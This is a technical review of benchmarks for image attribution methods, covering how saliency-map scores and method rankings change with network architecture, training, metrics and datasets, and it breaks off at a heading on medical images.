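Hesse and colleagues found that most of the attribution methods they tested scored highest on VGG-16, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on ViT-B/16. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, repeated the test for Integrated Gradients and came within 0.003 of the published values on ResNet-50. The table combines the two studies. Its scores for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 come from *DECAF*, which used only correctly classified pictures.

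| Network | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 68.4% | Built into the network | 0.797 |
| VGG-16 | 72.1% | Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.494 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.8% | Built into the network | 0.314 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7% | Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.137 |

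The more accurate the network, the lower the score. These five networks differ in many ways, so the table alone can't tell us why. Comparisons within one family are more informative, and Hesse and colleagues made several:

- Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers.
- Making ResNet-50 wider lowered the scores of most methods.
- Removing batch normalisation raised the score of every method tested.
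- Removing the bias terms as well (constants that a layer adds to its output) raised almost all of them further.

Hesse and colleagues repeated all of these comparisons except width on VGG networks, with the same results. Most of the changes that raised the score also lowered accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 75.1% without batch normalisation, and to 73.3% when bias terms were also removed. The researchers describe this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It is good evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and this particular score, at least within these two families of CNN.

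BagNet-33's design almost guarantees it a high score. The network scores small windows of the picture separately and averages the results, so its class score is a sum of local contributions, which its map displays. Deleting a patch therefore removes roughly the contributions that the map shows there. This is an advantage for anyone who wants an explanation patch by patch. Integrated Gradients, however, has to summarise a network in which the patches interact, and no list of 16 separate effects can do that fully, so the gap between 0.797 and 0.255 doesn't mean that it is a three times worse explanation method.

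Lei You also ranked the patches by the size of their true effect, ignoring its direction. If deleting a patch always lowered the class score, this ranking would match the target perfectly. Its correlation with the target was 0.67 on VGG-16, 0.38 on ResNet-50 and only 0.06 on ViT-B/16, so deleting a patch on ViT-B/16 must have raised the score roughly as often as it lowered it. Many of the effects that a map has to rank may be tiny, which could partly explain a low correlation. But small effects can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the most damaging patch lowers BagNet-33's accuracy by only 13 percentage points, compared with 18 for ViT-B/16, and BagNet-33 still gets the highest score.

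The ranking of the networks can also change with the dataset. *DECAF* introduces an attribution method of the same name, which gradually reveals a picture with and without a given patch and tracks the difference in the network's output. On ImageNet, its maps scored 0.64 on VGG-16, 0.39 on ResNet-50 and 0.11 on ViT-B/16. The ranking was reversed on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, with 0.48 for ViT-B/16, 0.45 for ResNet-50 and 0.29 for VGG-16. The FunnyBirds test removed body parts instead of square patches and replaced them in other ways, so the pictures were not the only difference. The reversal is still a reason not to treat the ImageNet ranking as a fixed property of the three architectures.

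Hesse and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as fairly stable across their three backbones, but the exceptions followed a pattern. XGrad-CAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM that uses one late layer, tended to be best on networks with high scores, while Integrated Gradients, which takes the whole network into account, tended to be best on those with low scores. In a later benchmark with more transformers, Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings from CNNs do not reliably transfer to transformers.

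Scores also depend on how the maps are processed. Taking absolute values cut the score of Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline from 0.255 to 0.125, although earlier studies had found that absolute values helped. Hesse and colleagues traced the difference to how much of the picture is missing. Earlier tests made one map of the intact picture and then deleted most of the picture. When Hesse and colleagues made a new map after every deletion step, signed values scored better than absolute values in that test too.

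### Architecture or training

Studies that compare ResNet-50 with VGG-16 usually compare one downloaded copy of each. The copies differ in training as well as architecture, and training can have a surprisingly large effect on the maps.

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept a pretrained backbone fixed and retrained only the classification layer on top. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 5 and 3 for two classes give the same probabilities as 7 and 5, so training does not favor either pair. But adding the same amount to both scores does change the result of an attribution method that works backwards from a single class score. Gairola and colleagues built two classification layers with identical predictions and made LRP maps for both, using a grid of pictures from different classes. With one layer,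 65.7% of the positive attribution fell on the correct picture, and with the other only 11.9% did.

Binary cross-entropy, which is computed separately for each class, penalises such shifts. Retraining the classification layer with it consistently improved localisation for several attribution methods, on both CNNs and vision transformers. A gap between two architectures could therefore come from how the last layer was trained. Shifts that vary from picture to picture can also affect the score of Hesse and colleagues, because they change the drop in a single class score that it uses.

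*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) varied both architecture and training across 12 networks. Ten were normal and robust versions of five CNN architectures, with each robust version trained on pictures slightly altered to fool it. The other two were ResNet-50s trained on both unaltered and altered pictures. The study applied up to nine attribution methods to each network and scored the resulting maps on four metrics.

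Whether robust networks were easier to explain depended on the explanation method. Maps from gradient methods located objects significantly better for robust networks than for normal ones. CAM methods showed no significant difference. Perturbation methods showed none on correctly classified pictures, but on a random sample of pictures they did better for normal networks. Researchers who used only the plain gradient would have concluded that robust training makes networks more explainable in general.

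For the other two metrics, robust networks scored better on deletion and normal networks scored better on insertion, whatever the family of methods. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to confidence, which is about 1.8 times lower in the robust networks. Lower probabilities reduce the area under either curve, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score. Across networks, mean confidence and mean deletion score correlated at 0.88. The researchers advise against using either metric to compare networks whose confidence differs.

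The same problem affects their ranking of architectures, which pools normal and robust versions and eight methods:

| Architecture | Pointing Game | Box overlap | Insertion | Deletion | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| DenseNet-161 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.75 |

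Box overlap measures how well a box drawn around the strongest part of the map matches the labelled box. The Pointing Game and deletion rank the five architectures in exactly opposite orders. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the five, ranks last on both localisation metrics (box overlap and the Pointing Game) and first on deletion, where its low confidence helps its score.

Nourelahi and colleagues recommend ResNet-50, which has the best average rank. It still ranks first when insertion and deletion are excluded, in line with their own advice. But the average rank doesn't show that the comparison between architectures depends on training. Among the normally trained networks, GoogLeNet had the best mean score on both localisation metrics, and ResNet-50 was fourth of five on the Pointing Game (80.1% against GoogLeNet's 84.6%). Robust training raised ResNet-50 to 84.6% and left GoogLeNet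 almost unchanged. The recommendation is therefore weakly supported for normally trained networks, which most people use.

### Stability under fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting instead ranked networks by how little their maps change during fine-tuning. They trained three CNNs, pretrained on ImageNet, to sort chest X-rays into five classes, updating only the new classification layer for the first ten passes through the training data and all layers after that. They compared the maps after pass 8 with those after pass 19, counting a pixel as highlighted if it reached at least a fifth of the map's range.

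InceptionV3 came first with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, as the table near the start showed. The overlaps in that table are weighted averages that give rare classes more influence. Tuberculosis made up 4% of the test X-rays but received 53% of the weight. The results by class look rather different:

| Class | Weight | LayerCAM: DenseNet201, InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201, InceptionV3 |
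|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | **0.833**, 0.806 | **0.816**, 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711, **0.774** | **0.677**, 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617, **0.775** | 0.615, **0.688** |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | **0.825**, 0.720 | **0.818**, 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695, **0.767** | 0.691, **0.725** |

The order of these two networks changes between the two methods in only one of the five classes, pneumonia. ResNet50V2 comes last in every class with both methods. InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM comes entirely from tuberculosis, which contributes 0.083 to an overall gap of 0.078. The test set contained only 141 tuberculosis X-rays.

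If every X-ray counts equally, the gap between the two networks with LayerCAM shrinks to about 0.02. This matches the 0.019 in Elangovan and Ting's significance test, where they call the effect negligible. In their conclusion, they describe the networks as roughly equal under LayerCAM. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 leads by 0.127 in the significance test. The explanation method clearly affects the size of the gap, but the evidence that it reverses the order of the networks is much weaker.

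The way of measuring stability matters at least as much as the method. Elangovan and Ting also computed the correlation between the full maps before and after fine-tuning, without a threshold:

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Correlation, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
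| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

By this measure, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both methods, although it has the lowest overlap with both. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest overlap but the lowest correlation. This may be because overlap is not corrected for chance. Two unrelated maps that each highlight seven eighths of the picture would overlap by about 0.78 on average, almost exactly InceptionV3's value. Large, diffuse maps can therefore look stable even if the pattern inside them has changed completely.

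The two attribution methods are also similar. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight, while LayerCAM multiplies each feature at each location by its own positive gradient. Because a standard InceptionV3 averages its last feature maps, as ResNet-50 does, LayerCAM in effect also uses one weight per feature map there. The two methods should then give nearly identical maps, provided that the extra weights in Grad-CAM++ stay close to one half, as they did in the VGG-16 picture that Lerma and Lucas examined. The difference between 0.720 and 0.404 for COVID-19 is therefore surprisingly large. It may come from how the software calculates the extra weights, and a second implementation would be a useful check.

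Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201 is consistent across methods because each of its layers receives the output of all earlier ones, and that InceptionV3 is less consistent because it processes several scales in parallel. But they trained only one network of each type, once, so any other difference between the networks could explain the results equally well. For instance, InceptionV3 started with a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Its score was 0.77 after pass 8, compared with 0.94 for DenseNet201, so it had more left to learn.

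A clearer reversal between two related methods had already appeared in 2023. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, scored maps on whether they stay the same when a harmless change to the picture, such as a flip, leaves the prediction unchanged, and whether they change when the prediction does. The table gives the averages over their five datasets, in percent:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
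|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 68.7 | 58.6 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 66.6 | 55.3 |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 63.8 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 58.5 | 42.9 |

Both transformers beat ConvNeXt on all five datasets with Grad-CAM, but ConvNeXt beat both of them on all five with Grad-CAM++. This reversal is too regular to attribute easily to chance or to the weighting of classes, and it is consistent with the instability of Grad-CAM++ on some transformers. ResNet-50 was last on average with both methods.

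Daroya and colleagues conclude that most methods explain transformers better than CNNs. Their score measures something different from the one used by Hesse and colleagues, who found what looks like the opposite. A map can respond correctly to changes and still rank the patches in the wrong order of importance. Such properties can diverge widely. SmoothGrad, for example, made maps much more stable in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, but it lowered the correctness of Integrated Gradients from 0.196 to 0.049 in the one by Hesse and colleagues.

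### Three objections to testing several methods

Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers should test a claim about stability with several attribution methods or restrict it to the method they used. They answer three objections.

The first objection is that one well-chosen method is enough. Elangovan and Ting reply that there is no agreed procedure for matching methods to architectures, and that stability under one method does not guarantee stability under another. This is a good answer to anyone who calls a network stable in general, but it has less force for a hospital that shows its doctors only one kind of attribution map. Elangovan and Ting seem to accept this, since they also propose that regulators certify a medical device together with a fixed attribution method.

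The second objection is that unstable explanations don't matter as long as the predictions stay accurate. Elangovan and Ting reply that doctors will lose trust if the maps for the same disease keep pointing to different regions. They add that the maps moved even on X-rays that every network classified correctly both times, so the movement can't be explained by corrected errors alone. But fine-tuning is meant to change a network. If InceptionV3 came to recognise pneumonia by better features, a correct map should have moved. Their experiment cannot show whether this happened because it measures the stability of the maps but not their correctness.

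The third objection is that different methods measure different things, so they should be expected to disagree. Elangovan and Ting partly agree, and rightly say that this is why a single method can't support a general claim. They also advise developers choosing among equally accurate networks to prefer the one whose stability varies least between methods, which here is DenseNet201. Two methods from the same family are weak evidence for that choice, and Elangovan and Ting leave perturbation, path-based and attention methods, as well as vision transformers, to future work.

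## Whether the ranking of methods carries over between architectures

Most people who need an explanation already have a network and can choose only the attribution method, so they need to know whether a method that ranks high on another architecture will also rank high on theirs. Two benchmarks test this directly. Nishankar and colleagues compared a CNN with seven networks that use attention and found that rankings carry over only weakly. Duan and colleagues compared CNNs with one another and rarely found strong agreement. Hesse and colleagues, however, describe their rankings as fairly stable across three backbones. The measured correlations differ less than these conclusions do.

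### Eleven methods on eight backbones

Nishankar and colleagues benchmarked 13 methods, 11 of which run on all eight backbones. They ranked these 11 by the Pointing Game on each backbone, then computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings for each of the 28 pairs of backbones. The mean correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Randomly shuffled rankings give a mean of 0.00, plus or minus 0.06, so the rankings agree more than they would by chance, but far less than the correlation of 1 that perfect transfer would give.

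The interval is probably too narrow to apply to a ninth network. It is almost the same as the interval calculated by treating the 28 correlations as independent, but each of the eight networks appears in seven of them, so one unusual network affects a quarter of the correlations.

Grad-CAM changes the most. It scores 0.98 on ResNet-50, where it ties for first, and 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, where it is last and does worse than a randomly chosen pixel (0.61). SmoothGrad is much steadier. It has the best average rank (2.94) and is never lower than joint fourth, although it is the sole winner on only one backbone. It is therefore a safe choice for an unfamiliar network, but not the best one for ResNet-50 or Swin-B.

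Recomputing the correlations from the published scores reproduces the 0.35 and shows where the disagreement lies:

| Pairs of backbones | Number of pairs | All 11 methods | Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is an EfficientViT | 15 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| One is an EfficientViT | 12 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Both are EfficientViTs | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All pairs | 28 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

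Method rankings carry over moderately well among the six backbones without linear attention, but they don't carry over at all between those six and the two EfficientViTs. The two CAM methods account for most of that failure. Excluding them raises the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 from 0.17 to 0.87.

Excluding the CAM methods after seeing the results again biases the comparison towards agreement, although Klein and colleagues also found these methods to be an exception, in a benchmark without linear attention. Even without them, the mean is only 0.60, so the CAM methods don't account for all the disagreement.

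Whether a network is a CNN or a transformer is a poor guide to whether a ranking of methods will apply to it. The lowest correlation between rankings in Nishankar and colleagues' data is −0.34, between Swin-B and EfficientViT-B1, which are both transformers. Nishankar and colleagues write that rankings are least related across the architectural extremes, but the correlation they give as an example is higher, at 0.17.

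### Exact outlines instead of boxes

Nishankar and colleagues also scored six methods with a stricter version of the energy-based Pointing Game, which uses the exact outline of each object instead of its bounding box. A flat map would score 0.18, the average share of the picture that the object covers.

Grad-CAM's perfect scores of 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2 fall to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. No method scores above 0.60 on any backbone, and VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance was largely an artefact of the boxes. However, their test replaced the box with the outline and, at the same time, the strongest pixel with the total attribution. Many of Grad-CAM's maps consist of cells 32 pixels wide, which spill over an outline even when centred on the object. Checking whether the strongest pixel falls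 within the outline would show how much of the drop comes from the boxes alone.

The table gives the energy scores for three backbones, with ranks in brackets. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 0.58 (1.5) | 0.40 (3.5) | 0.57 (1) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 (1.5) | 0.56 (1) | 0.27 (6) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 (3) | 0.44 (2) | 0.30 (5) |
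| SmoothGrad | 0.46 (4) | 0.40 (3.5) | 0.45 (2) |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (5.5) | 0.31 (5) | 0.39 (3) |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 (5.5) | 0.30 (6) | 0.38 (4) |

The short formula for Spearman's correlation assumes that there are no ties. With ties, one computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. If $r$ and $s$ are a method's ranks on two backbones, and 3.5 is the average of six ranks, then

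$$\rho = \frac{\sum (r-3.5)(s-3.5)}{\sqrt{\sum (r-3.5)^2\,\sum (s-3.5)^2}}$$

The rank correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is 13.75/√(16.5 × 17) = 0.82. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it is −1.5/√(16.5 × 17.5) = −0.09. A ResNet-50 user could keep roughly the same ranking after moving to ViT-B/16, but would have to evaluate the methods again after moving to EfficientViT-B2.

The four gradient methods keep the same order on all three backbones, apart from ties. Only the CAM methods change places with the others, dropping from near the top to the bottom. With only six methods, a correlation of about 0.82 would arise by chance roughly once in thirty times. Over all 28 pairs of backbones, the mean correlation is 0.37, close to the 0.35 found with boxes and eleven methods. The stricter metric therefore changes which methods look good much more than it changes how well rankings carry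 over.

### The same networks under other metrics

For each of five metrics, Nishankar and colleagues also ran a Friedman test. It ranks the methods on every backbone and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. The test statistic $\chi^2$ and the mean rank correlation $\bar\rho$ contain the same information. For $n$ methods on $m$ backbones,

$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(n-1) - 1}{m-1}$$

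For the Pointing Game, this gives (34.6/10 − 1)/7 = 0.35, as before. The formula also gives the mean correlation for the other four metrics:

| Metric | Friedman statistic | Mean rank correlation between backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 61.6 | 0.74 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 36.8 | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | 34.6 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 22.9 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 8.6 | −0.02 |

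With the same methods and networks, a ranking may carry over fairly well or not at all, depending on the metric. Rankings by sparseness carry over best but are the least useful. Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is, which depends heavily on the method's own resolution. LIME colours whole regions and RISE adds up large blurry masks, whatever network they explain. A ranking can therefore carry over well without containing much information about quality.

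A significant Friedman test shows only that the mean correlation between the backbones' rankings of the methods is above zero. Nishankar and colleagues report that the Pointing Game separates the methods decisively, but also that its rankings do not carry over cleanly. Both findings are consistent with its mean correlation of 0.35, which is clearly above 0 and clearly below 1. With only eight backbones, the follow-up test can separate two methods only if their average ranks differ by at least 5.34 places. In localisation, it separates SmoothGrad, which has the best average rank, only from the plain gradient and gradient times input.

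Faithfulness Correlation fails even the first test (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues computed each picture's correlation from 20 random sets of pixels. Correlations between two unrelated lists of 20 numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for single pictures had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. A single score is therefore almost entirely noise. They limit this conclusion to the standard settings, and using more or larger sets might make the metric informative.

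Methods may still differ in faithfulness on a given network, even though the test found no significant difference. The test can only detect a method that does consistently better or worse across backbones, so it would miss differences that change direction from one backbone to the next. This problem may also affect the other faithfulness metric, Faithfulness Estimate, on which Grad-CAM scores 0.229 with ResNet-50 and −0.093 with MaxViT-S. The test result for that metric is inconclusive (p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correcting for five tests).

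It is also unclear how many pictures the scores cover. Nishankar and colleagues state that every metric uses all 1,000. Averaging Faithfulness Correlation over 1,000 pictures should reduce the noise to about 0.007, but the methods' averages on a single backbone vary by 0.02 to 0.04, as they would with around 50 to 100 pictures. On five of the backbones, 53 of the 55 Pointing Game scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 pictures, but on the other three only 20 of 33 are.

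This is an inference from rounded numbers, and the results for individual pictures would show whether it is right. If so, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04. On MobileViT-v2, nine of the eleven methods score between 0.88 and 0.92, so their order would be mostly due to chance. Such noise lowers rank correlations, so the true agreement between backbones could be higher than 0.35, but the noise could hardly explain Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55.

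### Eight methods on CNNs alone

Duan and colleagues left out transformers, so their results show whether rankings carry over even among CNNs. The eight methods they compared all work backwards through the network: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but blocks negative signals on the way back, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map.

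The Meta-Rank benchmark scores faithfulness by the area under the curve of the network's accuracy as pixels are removed. It covers 13 combinations of network and dataset and tests each one twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant, for a total of 26 test cases.

The published comparison between architectures includes only three of the six networks (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19). Three pairs of networks, three datasets and two orders of removal give 18 correlations. Two were above 0.8, the threshold for "strong", and both were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on photographs of food.

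That threshold is demanding with only eight methods. If one method drops from first place to fifth and the other seven keep their order, the squared rank differences add up to 4² + 4 × 1² = 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76, which no longer counts as strong. LRP may move enough between architectures to have this effect. Duan and colleagues found that when the most relevant pixels were removed first on ImageNet, LRP was the worst method on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. LRP needs suitable rules for each architecture, so its rank may depend on the rules as much as on the network.

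By the same standard, two of the 28 Pointing Game correlations of Nishankar and colleagues are strong, eight are moderate and 18 are weak. Strong correlations make up 7% of the total, compared with 11% for Duan and colleagues. The two benchmarks therefore give quite similar results, although they use different metrics and have only a few methods in common.

Low correlations could also mean that the procedure gives unstable rankings. To check this, Duan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aerial photographs and ranked the methods after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. The final ranking differed by one change from those after 100 and 150 passes, and slightly more from the one after 50. This held for both orders of removal, so the procedure is repeatable when the network hardly changes. The check is weak, though, because the network keeps most of what it has already learned as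 training continues. Rankings might differ more between two ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights.

Changing the order in which pixels were removed disrupted the ranking of methods as much as changing the network. For each of the nine combinations of three networks and three datasets, Duan and colleagues correlated the ranking with the most relevant pixels removed first and the ranking with the least relevant removed first. None of the nine correlations was strong. Changing only the dataset gave strong correlations in only 5 of 18 cases. With VGG-19, for example, guided backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but was third from last on the food dataset. Changing only the network gave strong correlations in 2 of 18 cases, but the difference between 2 and 5 is too small to conclude that architecture matters more than data.

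### Does ROAD make rankings consistent?

ROAD fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, and its designers found that this made the two orders of removal agree. Duan and colleagues tested ROAD with both orders on ResNet-18, using aerial photographs, and on Inception-v4, using images of food. The correlations between these four cases were all moderate or weak, so by the study's standard ROAD did no better than plain removal.

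The four cases form six pairs. Two pairs differ only in the order of removal, and they are evidence that ROAD's original benefit does not reliably extend to other networks and data. In the other four, both the network and the dataset change, so nobody can tell which change caused ROAD's failure. Two networks are also a very small sample for judging a metric in general.

### Merging 26 rankings into one

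Duan and colleagues respond to the inconsistency by combining all the rankings. For each pair of methods, they take the share $P$ of test cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$ and convert it into log odds. The difference between the two methods' overall scores $\kappa$ should equal that number:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If one method beats another in 20 of 26 cases, for example, their scores should differ by the log odds, ln(20/6) = 1.20. Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight unknown scores. Usually no set of scores satisfies all of them, so the solution is approximate. When one method always beats another, the log odds are infinite and software has to cap them, which affects the highest and lowest scores.

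| Method | Merged score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Plain gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap of 0.25 between the top two methods corresponds to the first beating the second 56% of the time, or in about 15 of 26 cases, which is barely better than chance. Deconvolution is much more clearly last.

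Duan and colleagues argue, correctly, that merging reduces the bias of any single setting. But the result still depends on the mix of settings, and ten of the 26 cases use aerial photographs. A merged ranking also shows only how each method does on average across settings. If rankings really differ between networks, someone using VGG-19 needs the ranking for VGG-19, which the merged ranking doesn't show. The ranking doesn't hold across benchmarks either. Gradient times input comes first here, but it came 15th of the 19 attribution methods that Hesse and colleagues applied to a standard ResNet-50.

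### Why the benchmarks reach different verdicts

Part of the disagreement is only about wording. Klein and colleagues write that rankings typically generalise well, but the faithfulness rankings in their benchmark correlate at 0.72 between CNNs and transformers, which Duan and colleagues would call moderate. Hesse and colleagues judged stability from a plot of scores and gave no correlation between backbones. Their study and the one by Nishankar and colleagues both include ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. In the study by Nishankar and colleagues, the rankings for these two networks correlate at 0.48 with boxes and 0.82 with exact outlines. "Fairly stable" would reasonably describe the correlation of 0.82.

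The choice of backbones accounts for much of the rest. The low average that Nishankar and colleagues report depends on the EfficientViTs, which use linear attention, and none of the other three benchmarks includes a network of this kind. The breakdown of Nishankar and colleagues' scores tests this explanation directly, at least for localisation. But the choice of backbones can't explain why Duan and colleagues found so little strong agreement among ordinary CNNs.

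The metric probably can explain the disagreement between the two benchmarks, because changing it reorders methods even when the network stays the same. Hesse and colleagues scored their 19 methods on ResNet-50 with both their own single-patch metric and ordinary deletion in 32 steps. The two published lists of scores have a rank correlation of 0.37, almost the same as the mean correlation between different networks in the other benchmark. Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline falls from first to 15th. The fine-tuning used in the single-patch metric can't be the main cause of the reordering, since single-patch deletion without it gives a similar ranking (rank correlation 0.89).

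*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, shows the same thing with just three methods on ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients was best when the most relevant pixels were removed first, Grad-CAM when the score combined that order with the reverse, and SmoothGrad on infidelity, which uses random changes to the picture. Another *M4* metric averages a method's maps over nine networks and scores each network's map by its similarity to that average. This assumes that explanations carry over between networks, so if one architecture really does use different parts of the picture, a correct map for it will score badly.

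A more speculative explanation is the use of absolute values. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute values of all maps before scoring them. This leaves Grad-CAM and the plain gradient unchanged, because their maps have no negative values, but it removes information from the maps of methods such as Integrated Gradients. In the tests by Hesse and colleagues, taking absolute values moved Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline from first to ninth on ResNet-50. The loss could well be larger on ViT-B/16, where deleting a patch seems to raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. None of these benchmarks compares rankings across architectures both with and without absolute values.

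How stable a ranking looks may also depend on which methods are compared. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all estimate contributions relative to a baseline, and methods with similar scores can easily swap places in a list of eight. More than half of the 19 methods that Hesse and colleagues scored on ResNet-50 are versions of gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. If smoothing makes a method worse on every network, including smoothed versions will make rankings look more stable. Neither effect has been tested directly.

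The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters in the study by Nishankar and colleagues. They say their design cannot separate the effects of architecture and size, so they draw conclusions only about the direction of failures. Size is still unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's collapse, since EfficientViT-B2, with 24 million parameters, is about as large as ResNet-50. Differences in training are harder to rule out, because the study used only one downloaded network for each architecture.

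No one has measured how much of the disagreement comes from training. Nishankar and colleagues used one random seed throughout. Hesse and colleagues compared five seeds and found rank correlations of at least 0.996, but they fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-50 each time. A direct test would be to train several copies of each architecture from scratch with the same recipe. If rankings agreed no better between two ResNet-50s than between a ResNet-50 and a Swin-B, the disagreement could not be attributed to architecture.

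## Whether results carry over between datasets and domains

Testing on a new dataset usually means training or adapting a network for it, so the network changes too. Rankings can change even when the architecture stays the same. When Duan and colleagues changed only the dataset, just 5 of 18 correlations were strong. Several properties of the data could be responsible.

The size of the relevant region determines the chance level, which was about 61% for the photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used but would be only 2% for a lesion that fills 2% of a scan. One cell of Grad-CAM's usual 7 × 7 grid also covers about 2% of the picture, so the method can't trace the shape of anything that small. Researchers also often align brain scans to a common template, which puts each structure in nearly the same place in every scan, so even a map that never changed could locate it.

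Resolution affects the metrics as well as the maps. Some faithfulness metrics remove 100 random sets of pixels, which is a much smaller sample of the possible sets in a 224 × 224 image (50,176 pixels) than in a 28 × 28 image (784 pixels). In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) removed random sets of segments instead, which made the scores much more repeatable on large photographs.

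The number of classes limits how far a network's score for a class can fall when pixels are removed. The network must assign even a blank picture to some class. With two classes, this is often the class of the original picture, and then removing pixels barely lowers the score, however good the map is. In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, where lower deletion scores are better, ten of the eleven methods scored above 0.7 on breast ultrasound images, which fall into two classes. With the same architecture, no method scored above 0.17 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This difference does not necessarily mean that the maps for ultrasound are worse.

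Datasets also differ in what researchers know about the correct explanation. Object outlines are at best a rough guide to the features a network relied on, and only specially designed tasks come close to revealing which features it must have used.

### From digits to photographs

Gevaert and colleagues scored attribution methods on 256 correctly classified pictures from each of eight datasets. They used a small CNN for the two datasets with 28 × 28 pictures, ResNet-20 for three with 32 × 32 pictures, and ResNet-18 for three with 224 × 224 photographs.

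The cleanest comparison is between MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Both have small greyscale pictures in ten classes, and the architecture was the same. Most methods beat a random map on nearly every metric on MNIST, but on FashionMNIST the CAM methods, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, SmoothGrad and VarGrad did significantly worse than the rest. This may be because a digit is a thin stroke on an empty background, so any map that follows the stroke does well, whereas clothing fills much of the picture.

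The ranking of two related methods, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which takes more computation, reversed between datasets. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP gave the better map for 60% to 80% of pictures on most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs, and on MNIST DeepLIFT gave the better map for most pictures on almost every metric. Each dataset was tested with a different network, so the reversal could be due to the dataset or the network.

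Gevaert and colleagues also scrambled each network's weights and counted a rank correlation above 0.2 between the old and new maps as a failure. XRAI passed on MNIST, the only dataset on which its designers had run the test, but failed on others. XRAI scores regions found by segmenting the picture, so its maps may keep the picture's outlines whatever the weights are. For five older methods, earlier results carried over to all eight datasets. The plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients passed on every dataset, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every dataset. Pass-or-fail results probably carry over more easily than rankings because they are less demanding.

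Results were similar across the three datasets of large photographs. On each, methods with coarse maps did better on some metrics and methods with fine maps did better on others. Since all three were tested with ResNet-18, this is some evidence that results carry over better between collections of ordinary photographs than from digits to photographs. Gevaert and colleagues still recommend measuring again for every new use.

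### Photographs and medical images

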